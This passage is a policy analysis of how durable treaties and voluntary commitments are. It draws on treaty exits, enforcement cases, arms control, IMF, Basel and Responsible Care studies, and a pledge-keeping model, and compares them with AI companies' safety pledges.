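Leaving a treaty doesn't cancel a state's responsibility for earlier violations (Helfer 2010, *Exiting Custom*). The International Criminal Court's founding treaty has a similar rule. The Philippines left the court in March 2019, but in March 2025 Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant, over killings that took place while the country was a member.

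### The United States leaves the Paris Agreement

President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. The agreement had entered into force on 4 November 2016. It barred states from withdrawing during its first three years and required at least twelve months' notice after that (Huikuri 2023). The United States gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day it could, and its membership ended on 4 November 2020.

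Joe Biden won the presidential election held the day before. He accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside it.

The Paris Agreement's exit clause delayed Trump's first withdrawal by three years and five months, long enough for voters to replace him. It did much less to preserve American climate policy, because Trump had said in 2017 that the country would immediately stop carrying out the agreement, and countries have no legal duty to meet the emissions targets they set for themselves. By his second term, the three-year bar on giving notice had expired. Trump ordered another withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the government gave notice a week later, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

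Other treaties make leaving easier or harder. Members of the International Monetary Fund can leave at any time, Huikuri notes, while the Energy Charter Treaty continues to apply to existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires only about three months' notice.

### How often states leave

In *Exiting Treaties*, the first systematic count, Helfer (2005) found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. States had withdrawn at least once from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. Helfer still thought that other lawyers had underestimated withdrawal, because from 1975 onwards a state left a treaty about once every ten days.

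Thirty-seven of the 265 treaties dating from 1945 to 1949 (14 per cent) had lost at least one member, a much higher share than among recent treaties. But older treaties had also had longer to lose members, more than fifty years for one from 1947 compared with about five for one from 1999, so the figures don't establish Helfer's suggestion that treaties may have a "shelf life".

The count also mixes exits of very different importance. It includes cases where foreign ministries withdrew from obsolete treaties and where states left an old convention because they had joined its replacement. It omits threats to leave, withdrawal notices that states retracted before the notices took effect, and all exits from bilateral treaties. It is therefore not a count of abandoned commitments.

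Helfer also distinguishes leaving a treaty from breaking it. A state that leaves gives up the seat and vote that a state in breach usually keeps, but it leaves openly and on terms the other parties accepted in advance. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, and it was going to miss that target by a wide margin. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended. A list of treaty breaches would leave out Canada's failure, much as a list of broken company promises would leave out a pledge that Anthropic withdrew before it had to choose whether to pause.

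Some states leave international organisations in order to bargain. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in 1984 and returned in 2003 after UNESCO had dealt with American complaints. It has since left and rejoined once more, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* analyses withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and finds that organisations generally survive the loss of a single member, but that the risk of collapse grows with the share of members that leave.

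### Treaties with an end date

Many treaties end because their parties meant them to. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) describes how trained coders used the text of each agreement to answer more than 500 questions about its design. The sample later grew to 234 agreements. The table gives the main results, mostly from *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book.

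| Provision | How common it is |
|---|---|
| Any kind of flexibility | 96% of agreements |
| Withdrawal clause | 70% |
| Fixed duration | Most agreements, including over 80% of those on economics and just over half of those on the environment |
| Monitoring | Just over half |
| Dispute settlement | About half, but under a third of those on the environment |
| Formal punishment | Almost half of those on economics and human rights, and far fewer on the environment and security |
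| Escape clause, which excuses a state from a duty without its leaving | 19% |

Koremenos argues that states deliberately choose how long a treaty lasts and how it is enforced. If they can't foresee how an agreement will turn out, they may refuse to sign it without an end date. They also have little reason to include punishments for violating a technical standard if nobody gains by violating it.

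A five-year agreement that expires after five years has lasted as long as its parties wanted. A fair comparison with the AI pledges should therefore consider how long each text lasted relative to what its makers intended. A planned expiry can still cause problems if the parties have no replacement ready. When the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) expired in 2009, the United States lost its right to inspect Russian nuclear bases for more than a year.

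One party to a treaty will find it hard to weaken the text, because an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it. But a state can ask for easier terms when it joins by making a reservation, which excludes or changes part of the treaty's effect on that state. In Koremenos's sample, 32 per cent of human rights agreements had reservations when they entered into force, compared with 1 per cent of economic agreements.

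Trinidad and Tobago tried to use a reservation to weaken a treaty commitment it had already made. The country belonged to a protocol that let people complain to the UN's Human Rights Committee, and it didn't want complaints from death row prisoners to delay executions. In 1998 it left the protocol and rejoined on the same day with a reservation excluding those prisoners. The committee refused to accept the reservation in 1999, and the country left for good in 2000. A company that wanted a similar exception to its own voluntary commitment could have made it by editing the document.

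### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A state can belong to a treaty for decades without doing what it requires. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the journal *PNAS* the first attempt to combine all the statistical studies of what treaties achieve. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, but only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine.

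*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results of these studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty. Studies associated it with more child labour, while they associated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less.

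Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies were the only design choice studied that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for the AI commitments, which rely heavily on published reports and outside reviewers. But companies have customers and staff who can leave, so they may respond to publicity more than governments do.

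The claim that most treaties "do not work" is stronger than the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade have either failed or not had enough rigorous study, which are very different findings. The researchers compared studies of different things by converting each result into a z-statistic, which measures how far the result is from zero relative to its uncertainty. A small effect in a very large study can therefore count for more than a large effect in a small one. An average can also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. That treaty restricts trade in the chemicals with states that haven't joined, which fits the finding about enforcement.

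Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found larger effects than studies that measured from ratification or entry into force, even though a signature alone usually doesn't oblige a state to carry out the treaty.

### What enforcement consists of

An international court can usually hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. Fewer than half of the UN's members accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and they can withdraw their acceptance. The United States did so in October 1985, after the Court had agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint against it for supporting rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The Court still ruled for Nicaragua in 1986. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991.

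More often, the injured state has to act for itself. It may take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that international law permits in response to a breach. They must be proportionate, must aim to make the other state comply, and must not involve force. In May 1978 French police stopped Pan Am's passengers from leaving their plane in Paris, because the airline had switched to a smaller aircraft in London and France thought an air treaty prohibited this. The United States ordered a halt to some of Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and the two governments soon agreed to arbitration. The arbitrators decided that Pan Am had been entitled to change planes and that the American response was lawful.

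Countermeasures suit treaties that benefit both sides, because each side can withhold something the other wants. They are nearly useless for enforcing human rights treaties. A government that mistreats its own citizens loses nothing if another government responds by mistreating its own, and the law also forbids that response. This may partly explain why Hoffman and colleagues found effects for trade treaties but not for human rights treaties.

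Inspectors can discover a breach but usually can't punish it. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to eighteen times a year. If either country found a violation, it could raise the matter in a joint commission or leave the treaty.

Domestic courts can rely on police and prisons to enforce their rulings, but they apply a treaty only as far as their own country's law requires. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexicans, later sentenced to death, of their treaty right to contact their consulate, and it ordered a review of their cases. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that this judgment had no direct force in American courts because Congress had not passed a law to carry it out, though it acknowledged that nobody disputed the country's obligation under international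 law. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. Most treaties leave this problem to each country, and in Koremenos's earlier sample, 70 per cent of agreements were not at all explicit about domestic legislation.

### The World Trade Organization without its appeal judges

For its first 24 years, the World Trade Organization (WTO) had perhaps the strongest enforcement system of any worldwide treaty. A state that thought another had broken the trade rules could complain to a panel of experts, and the loser could appeal to the seven-member Appellate Body. The WTO adopted the final ruling unless every state, including the winner, objected, so the loser could not block it. If the loser did not comply, the winner could get permission to retaliate. In October 2019, for example, the United States gained the right to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year because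 of subsidies to Airbus.

Appointing a member of the Appellate Body requires every state's agreement. From 2017 the United States, which complained that the body had exceeded its powers, blocked all new appointments. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear an appeal, and by the end of 2020 it had none.

Panels can still rule on complaints, but the WTO can't adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A state that loses can therefore block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore, and the United States did it the next month over its steel and aluminium tariffs. The European Union and some other members have agreed to use arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body in disputes among themselves, but the United States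 has not joined them.

The trade rules have not changed, and by Hart's test they are as valid as they were in 2018, but a state that breaks them can now usually prevent authorised retaliation. In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on goods from most of the world, above many of the limits it had accepted in the WTO. Most governments responded by bargaining with Washington directly.

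### Arms control

Arms control is a hard test of whether treaty rules last, because a state that complies while a rival cheats may be risking its survival. Most arms control treaties, like the Limited Test Ban Treaty, let a party withdraw if its "supreme interests" are threatened. Helfer points out that the departing state is the only judge of whether such a threat exists. Anthropic is similarly the only judge of its evidence about competitors.

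The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles by 1991. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. No court could settle the dispute, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations, alleging a material breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

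Russia then said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did. This voluntary promise held no better than the treaty. Russia fired an intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024 and announced the following August that it no longer considered itself bound by the promise.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two governments extended its ten-year term once, by the five years the treaty allowed. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, although Russia said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It had lasted as long as its terms permitted and nobody had weakened its text, but for its last three years Russia openly refused to carry out the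 provisions that let the United States check Russian compliance.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, requires a state that leaves to explain its reasons and give six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in mid-2025, citing the threat from Russia, and had left by the end of February 2026. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012. All five kept to the convention while they felt fairly safe, then lawfully left when they thought they might need mines. About 160 states remain parties, and most of them are far from Russia. A state that is at war when its notice runs out must stay in the convention until the war ends, so Ukraine couldn't leave. It instead announced that it was suspending the convention, although the text doesn't provide for suspension.

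The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has lasted much longer. All its members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. *(Re)discovering the continent* describes how the two superpowers and the states without nuclear weapons bargained long and hard over the treaty's duration before settling on a fixed term. The term was 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

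Members may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, half of what the INF Treaty required, so an unusually strict exit clause can't explain why so few have tried to leave. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first fifty years, only North Korea announced its withdrawal. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and argued that it had only one more day to wait.

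The number of parties matters more. The INF Treaty ended when the United States left, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty continued without North Korea. Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also brings help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that inspectors are visiting neighbouring states. Most members never had a weapons programme, so their decades of compliance are weak evidence that the treaty restrained them. Iraq and Libya secretly pursued nuclear weapons while they were members. But joining did require a real sacrifice from a few states, such as South Africa, which dismantled its six nuclear bombs before it joined in 1991.

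## Whether legal form explains durability

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged it to, so its compliance since 1991 doesn't show whether the legal duty made any difference. Most comparisons between law and voluntary promises have this problem. A rule may last because it is law, or because the people who made it law already meant to follow it.

Not being law makes AI companies' safety commitments less likely to last only if legal form itself makes rules last. If governments tend to put promises that are easier to keep into treaties, turning the Seoul pledge into a treaty would not make anybody more likely to keep it.

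### How legal form could help

Legal form can make a commitment slower to leave, as the Paris Agreement's exit clause did for the United States.

Domestic courts and officials can also enforce a law by imposing fines or ordering a company to stop. The other signatories of a voluntary pledge can do little except complain.

Breaches may be clearer too, because legislators usually define their terms and give someone authority to interpret them. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, only California's statute gave a court any authority to interpret OpenAI's framework.

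Finally, making law takes effort, so it can show that a promise is serious. A government that spends months persuading its parliament to ratify a treaty probably intends to comply. A company can join a pledge like the one made in Seoul with little effort, so joining is weaker evidence that it intends to comply.

A voluntary arrangement can have some of these advantages, and a treaty can lack any of them. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, is vague about private companies and easy to leave.

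### Easy promises are easy to keep

By the mid-1990s, several scholars of international relations had noticed that states mostly comply with their treaties even when nobody enforces them. They concluded that breaches usually come from unclear wording or a lack of resources, and that advice and better information would help more than punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that this conclusion was badly flawed.

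They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts about the same number of mistakes in each. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Similarly, states choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

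Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They give the example of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they had no agreement. Cutting tariffs makes both better off, but each could gain by cheating, and the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the agreement as the cuts get deeper. The threat of two periods of retaliation can support a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

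The real cases that Downs and colleagues discuss mostly fit their argument. The first Soviet–American strategic arms agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Trade agreements became more demanding in the 1990s, and governments strengthened the system for punishing violations at the same time. Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that the first cuts under the Montreal Protocol, which is usually considered a triumph, mostly codified what polluters were already prepared to do. Governments later tightened that treaty a great deal, so the criticism applies best to its early years.

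Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, and Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude. They also accept that some arms treaties made deep cuts with little enforcement, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet Union explains much of this. Their argument shows that a high rate of compliance is poor evidence that treaties have an effect, not that they have none. The same is true of AI pledges, since publishing a framework on time is an easy commitment to keep.

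### Thirty years of data on one treaty article

Political scientists have tried hardest to separate the two explanations in studies of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A country that accepts this article promises to let people obtain foreign currency to pay ordinary bills abroad, such as import bills or loan interest. A government running out of foreign currency may badly want to break that promise, and the Fund rarely punishes a breach. Members can wait as long as they like before accepting the article, but they can't take their acceptance back.

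Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that the legal commitment nevertheless gives a government more to lose by reversing its policy. It sets a precise standard for the government's conduct, subjects the country to regular consultations with the Fund's staff, and gives investors and other governments grounds to complain. Markets then do most of the enforcing, because a government that breaks its word loses its reputation for protecting property. After allowing for economic conditions, Simmons estimated that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other members to restrict payments.

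Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76 per cent, but much of this gap opened before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years before signing. The Fund generally urged countries to remove their restrictions first and invited them to sign afterwards.

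Von Stein compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. Some of the reasons governments sign, such as a real commitment to open markets, are also hard to measure. Von Stein therefore built a statistical model that jointly estimated which countries would sign and how signatories and non-signatories would behave, and allowed unmeasured factors to affect both. In it, the commitment made countries 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in their first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries, admitting those that were going to comply anyway.

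In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that signs in good faith may still be tempted to break its promise in a crisis it didn't foresee, and may resist because it has signed. They also thought von Stein was wrong to treat the early removal of restrictions as evidence against the treaty's influence, because countries that removed them to prepare for signing were responding to the treaty. By the same reasoning, the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have contributed to South Africa's decision.

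Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections are fairly damaging. Von Stein had changed several parts of Simmons's model at once. When they kept the other changes and removed only the correction for selection, the estimated effect in the first year rose from 9.8 points to 13.7, so selection explained only a modest part of the disagreement. They also paired countries that signed with similar countries that didn't, and found pairs for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signings they examined. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 points less likely to restrict payments, although the margin of error ran from 3.9 to 43.1.

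Pairing can't remove unmeasured differences, which was von Stein's original worry. Simmons and Hopkins used proxies for political will, such as whether a country had already opened itself to foreign investment. Signing Article VIII probably changed how some governments behaved, at least for a year or two, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Even the larger estimate doesn't show that the promise's legal force made the difference. Both sides compared countries that had made a legal promise under Article VIII with countries that had not. To isolate the effect of legal form, they would have needed a third group of countries that had publicly made the same promise without legal force. Investors who punish a government for breaking a promise might do so whether or not the promise was in a treaty.

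### Non-binding rules that have lasted

Some international rules have lasted for decades without binding anyone under international law. Central banks and bank supervisors from a group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974, and under its charter, its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should have capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted that standard.

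The Basel rules lasted partly because governments wrote them into domestic law, so a bank that ignores them can lose its licence. But their content has changed over time. The second accord, in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were, which often reduced the capital they had to hold. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Basel Committee raised capital requirements. In 2023, American regulators proposed rules to implement the last part of the third accord. After banks objected, the regulators said in 2024 that they would roughly halve the planned increase in capital requirements for the largest banks.

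The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering. It can't fine a country, but it puts more pressure on governments than most treaties do. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses, and foreign banks become more cautious about dealing with them. Kida and Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its national income. Pakistan spent four years on the list and completed 34 required actions, including new laws, before the task force removed it in 2022.

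Nuclear testing allows a comparison between a non-binding practice and a treaty on the same subject. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. At the end of 2025 nine had not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Yet the five recognised nuclear powers had stopped announced test explosions by 1996, and none was known to have resumed them by the end of 2025. The American moratorium had lasted 33 years by then, about two years longer than the INF Treaty was in force.

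The moratorium had some legal basis. Congress enacted a nine-month ban in 1992, and President Clinton later extended it. States that have signed the test-ban treaty also arguably have a duty not to defeat its purpose. In any case, the United States gave up relatively little by stopping, because it had carried out more than a thousand tests and could learn much of what it needed from computers. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had more to learn from testing, all tested after 1996. Downs and colleagues would have predicted this.

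The moratoria also have better monitoring than many treaties in force. More than 300 stations and laboratories monitor for explosions and for radioactive particles in the air, and they detected all six North Korean tests. Nobody has an equivalent way to discover that an AI company has skipped a safety test.

### What Responsible Care did

The closest precedent for the AI pledges may be Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than a hundred management practices. The codes required no specific reduction in pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as AI companies set their own thresholds.

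King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996 to test whether the programme worked. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. The association, whose approach a member of its board described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes.

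Dirtier companies were also more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Article VIII screened out most countries that weren't ready to comply, but Responsible Care admitted the companies with the most to gain from looking responsible. King and Lenox suggest that membership could hide the difference between good and bad companies. A pledge that anyone can join without changing anything is therefore a poor signal of resolve, and may even be misleading.

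*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, corrected more carefully for which companies joined. A company joins with all its plants at once, so pressure on a plant in New Jersey can bring a plant in Louisiana into the programme. The study used such differences in pressure to compare 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, and again found no reduction in pollution. In several of its models, members' plants did 7 to 9 per cent worse. That estimate varies with the method, so the safer finding is that there was no improvement.

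From 2005 the association required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* examines 821 plants and finds no discernible effect on pollution on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, find no significant average effect on accidents either. The certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, and the Joint Commitment's auditors could end up doing much the same.

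Responsible Care still exists more than 35 years after it began. A voluntary text can evidently last a long time, particularly if it requires little.

### A law that lasted 448 days

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. One of its provisions required the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, using powers that Congress had granted in the Defense Production Act of 1950. The order was valid law by the tests of Kelsen and Hart. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, after 448 days. Anthropic's pledge to pause was never law, but it lasted 889 days, from 19 September 2023 to 24 February 2026.

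This comparison refutes the claim that law always outlasts voluntary promises, but it overstates how durable the pledge was. Anthropic greatly widened the exception for careless competitors in October 2024, so the pledge lasted only about 390 days at its original strength. By that measure, the executive order lasted slightly longer. The pledge also never obliged Anthropic to stop work on a model, so its duration is little evidence of whether the company would have kept it under pressure.

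The next president can revoke an executive order without anyone else's agreement, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a new statute to repeal SB 53. The number of people who must agree to change a rule is probably a better guide to whether its text will survive than whether it counts as law.

### When it pays to keep a pledge

A simple condition helps to separate the effects of law from those of reputation. Suppose a company cares only about its own interests. It will keep a pledge if

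G ≤ pF + Vδ/(1−δ)

G is what the company gains by breaking the pledge once. p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size, so pF is the expected penalty. V is what being trusted is worth to the company in each period, perhaps a year. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, converts a benefit one period away into its value today.

If the company breaks its pledge, it loses V in every later period. Those losses are worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to Vδ/(1−δ). When δ is 0.9, the total is nine times V.

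In the table, the company gains 100 by breaking the pledge. Unless a row gives a different value, p is 0.2, F is 1 and δ is 0.9.

| Case | Cost of breaking the pledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V = 10 | 0.2 + 90 = 90.2 | Breaks it |
| V = 12 | 0.2 + 108 = 108.2 | Keeps it |
| V = 10, and the penalty is certain | 1 + 90 = 91 | Breaks it |
| V = 10, and the penalty is 50 | 10 + 90 = 100 | Just keeps it |
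| V = 12, and δ is 0.8 | 0.2 + 48 = 48.2 | Breaks it |
| V = 12, and there is only a half chance that anyone finds out | 0.1 + 54 = 54.1 | Breaks it |

A small increase in the value of trust changes the result, but making a small penalty certain does not. Patience (δ) matters even more. A company that expects the race to end in a few years has little use for a good reputation afterwards, so its δ is effectively low. The last row shows why clear wording and good monitoring can matter more than a fine.

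If each unit is a million dollars, the penalty in the first two rows is SB 53's maximum for one violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about a million dollars every eight minutes, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The example's $100 million gain is only about thirteen hours' revenue, and releasing a leading model three months early could easily be worth more.

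Larger legal penalties could deter a breach on their own. The European Union's maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic if its revenue stayed at that level for a year. A one-in-five chance of the full fine has an expected cost of about $400 million, enough to deter the breach in the example even if the company's reputation did not suffer.

However, a company pays no penalty if it lawfully amends the pledge first. F then disappears from the condition, however large it was. That leaves only the loss of trust, which may be smaller because the company has been open about the change. Suppose that the company would lose trust worth 12 a year by breaking the pledge, but only 6 by amending it. The total loss from amending is 54, so a company that would never break its pledge would still gain by rewriting it. This fits what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google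 DeepMind did with their promises to pause, although they gave other reasons.

A notice period would make amendment less attractive. If the company had to wait a year, its gain of 100 would be worth 90 today, and in a fast race the gain might disappear. Treaties often require notice but SB 53 does not, so this protection depends on what a law contains. A company could also put a notice period in a voluntary policy.

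Nobody knows what V is for a real AI company. Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, even though it had dropped its pledge in February, so any loss of customers' trust was too small to be visible in its revenue. It may have lost more trust among its own staff or governments. The condition also leaves out people who keep promises because they think they should, and a company may have many of them.

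### Voluntary promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers for a large prize, in which they are free to make a safety promise but face a penalty for breaking it. In each round, a developer can take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

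The outcome depends on the chance of disaster. In one of the main examples, a developer that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is above about 78 per cent, developers learn to be careful without any rules. Below about 33 per cent, they do better as a group by taking the risk. In between, they would be better off if everyone were careful, but competition pushes them to be reckless.

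Han and colleagues then let simulated developers promise each other to take precautions. If one breaks the promise, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. Developers that never promised face no penalty. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies have done best.

Promises with penalties made developers much more careful in the middle range, where competition would otherwise make them reckless. Punishing every risk-taker also discouraged risks that were worthwhile in the model, and promises with penalties avoided this problem. When punishing put the punisher at a large disadvantage and didn't slow the offender enough, some developers made the promise and broke it. The researchers conclude that voluntary commitments need enforcement to be effective, and acknowledge that this makes their proposal closer to hard law than soft law.

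The promises in the model are conditional, like several of the real ones. A developer willing to commit takes precautions only if its rival commits too. But a competitor can impose the penalty instead of the state, so the model supports the claim that promises need sanctions more strongly than the claim that they need to be law. The Seoul pledge has no sanctions from either states or competitors.

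In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, which is an important gap for frontier AI. Counting the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would make far fewer risks worth taking and make it much less attractive to let a reckless company stay out of the agreement. The simulated developers also can't amend a promise after making it.
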